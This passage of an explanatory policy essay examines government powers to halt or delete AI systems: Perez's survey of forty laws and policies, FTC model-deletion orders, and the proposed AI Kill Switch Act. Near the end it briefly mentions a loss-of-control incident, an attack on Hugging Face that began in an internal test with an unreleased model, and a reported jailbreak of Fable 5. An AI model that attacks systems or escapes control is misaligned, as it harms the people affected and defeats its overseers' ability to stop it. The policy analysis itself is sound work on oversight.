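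Asian laws give governments more direct control. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has a good reason not to. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, allows agencies to require a temporary suspension or a reassessment of a system after a serious incident. Reassessment is a natural step before a restart, but the law doesn't make restarting conditional on it. Under China's 2026 rules on humanlike AI services, a provider that stops a service because of a major security threat must store the relevant records. Perez calls this the only provision in current law that even partly answers the question of what to preserve.

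### A survey of forty instruments

These examples come mostly from Perez's survey of forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. He found binding requirements to stop something in only seven: the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's law, and a California law on labelling AI-generated content. Only the EU act, Vietnam's law and one of the Korean laws provide for stopping a system while it is running. The others apply to a service or to someone's right to use a system. California's labelling law, for instance, requires a developer to revoke the licence of a customer who has removed the system's ability to label its output, but everyone else can keep using the system.

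None of the forty fully explains how several companies should coordinate a halt, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again. No law in force specifies who may authorise a return to service or what evidence that person would need.

The figure of seven out of forty makes these requirements look slightly rarer than they are. Perez counts 13 American statutes on companion chatbots separately, although they all address much the same problem. Counting them as one would reduce the total to 28, a quarter of which would have a binding requirement. The forty also include technical standards and companies' own policies, which are voluntary. But the finding about restarts doesn't depend on how he counts, because none of the forty gives a complete account.

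Perez proposes rules for one type of halt, an emergency order to the companies that supply AI agents with computing power or connect them to other services. Each order would give reasons and expire after a short period unless the government showed again that it was needed. It would also state the conditions for resuming and who could certify that the agent had met them. Affected parties could get a prompt review.

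The conditions and the named certifier would fill the main gap in the AI Kill Switch Act. With an expiry date, officials must justify a long halt, which matters when an order to a data centre may also affect customers who have done nothing wrong. But an automatic expiry could let a dangerous agent resume because somebody missed a deadline.

### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, has ordered companies to permanently destroy AI models built with data they should not have had. In 2019 it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete data taken from Facebook users, along with any algorithms derived from it. It issued a similar order against the photo company Everalbum in 2021. In 2022 a settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built with data it had collected from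 children without their parents' consent.

The FTC acted slowly in these cases. It investigated Everalbum, wrote a complaint and negotiated a settlement, which it announced in January 2021. It then invited public comments and made the order final in May. The company had 90 days from then to delete its models, so the deadline fell about seven months after the announcement.

The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer to a safety case, because the FTC accused the company of using face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and not to use the technology for security for five years. It had stopped using the system in 2020, about three years earlier, so nobody was relying on deletion to stop the harm.

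A pause would not serve the FTC's purpose of denying companies the benefit of unlawful data, because a company could use the model once the pause ended. Investigators could also establish whether Everalbum had its users' consent without keeping the model, because consent depends on what the company told users and what settings it gave them. In an emergency, investigators may need to know whether an AI agent is likely to attack a power grid, which depends on the model itself.

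These orders are therefore a weak precedent for deleting a dangerous model in an emergency. If anything, they support a pause, since the FTC can ask a court for a temporary injunction to stop something at once and seek a permanent remedy later. The companies also put up little resistance. Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid settled, and the bankrupt Cambridge Analytica did not answer the complaint. A developer ordered to destroy its most valuable model would surely contest the order, and courts might then want stronger evidence.

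The same remedy would be much harsher for a large general-purpose model. Everalbum's models did one job and depended heavily on its users' photos. If unlawful data made up a thousandth of the training data for a model with thousands of uses, deleting the whole model would destroy much that had nothing to do with the violation. A fine might be fairer, or a ban on selling the model until the company had replaced it, though retraining without the data would still be expensive.

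The Secretary of Homeland Security might also require a company to preserve a halted model that the FTC had told it to delete, and the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't settle which order would prevail. The sensible course would be to seal the model, let the safety investigators finish, and delete it afterwards.

### Objections to shutdown powers

Critics of the AI Kill Switch Act worry most about abuse. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that a government switch over any information technology would be "extraordinarily dangerous" in the wrong hands, and he sees a conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. A 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because people feared it would threaten speech and create a single point of failure.

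Under the bill, according to Anadolu Agency, the company would carry out the order itself and Homeland Security would have no direct access to its servers. This is an important difference from a central switch. The Secretary would also have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but that is a weak check because the same president can normally fire both. The preservation duty is a better protection, since a court that finds an order unlawful can give the company its model back. But a government that wanted to punish a company could still keep its model off for months during the case, because the Secretary could continue the halt without anyone else's agreement.

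A related objection is that a shutdown could disrupt customers. The AI Kill Switch Act directs the Secretary to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to consider the same risk. Neither would guarantee that a hospital had a working substitute when a shutdown was ordered. The AI Kill Switch Act also doesn't provide for compensating customers or developers if an order is mistaken.

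Thierer argues that the act would put American companies at a disadvantage because it would not apply to Chinese systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the act, replies that "brakes are the reason cars go fast," arguing that customers will trust companies that can stop their agents. Neither offers figures. Maintaining a switch probably wouldn't cost much, since companies that sell access over the internet can already cut off their users. Halting a company's best model indefinitely would cost far more, and competitors abroad would benefit more the longer the halt lasted.

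The bill might also miss the emergencies that inspired it. Lieu's office says the bill addresses both the attack on Hugging Face and the problems with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But it covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast notes that the Hugging Face attack began in an internal test with a model that OpenAI had not released. The Fable 5 case is doubtful too, because nobody had shown that the reported jailbreak caused any harm. Officials would have to read "loss of control" very broadly to include it.

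Congress could fix the first problem by treating a test as over once the system leaves its controlled environment, and by covering unreleased models. To cover cases like Fable 5, it would have to let officials act on a risk before an incident occurs. That would make mistaken orders more common, and companies would need a reliable way to get their models back.
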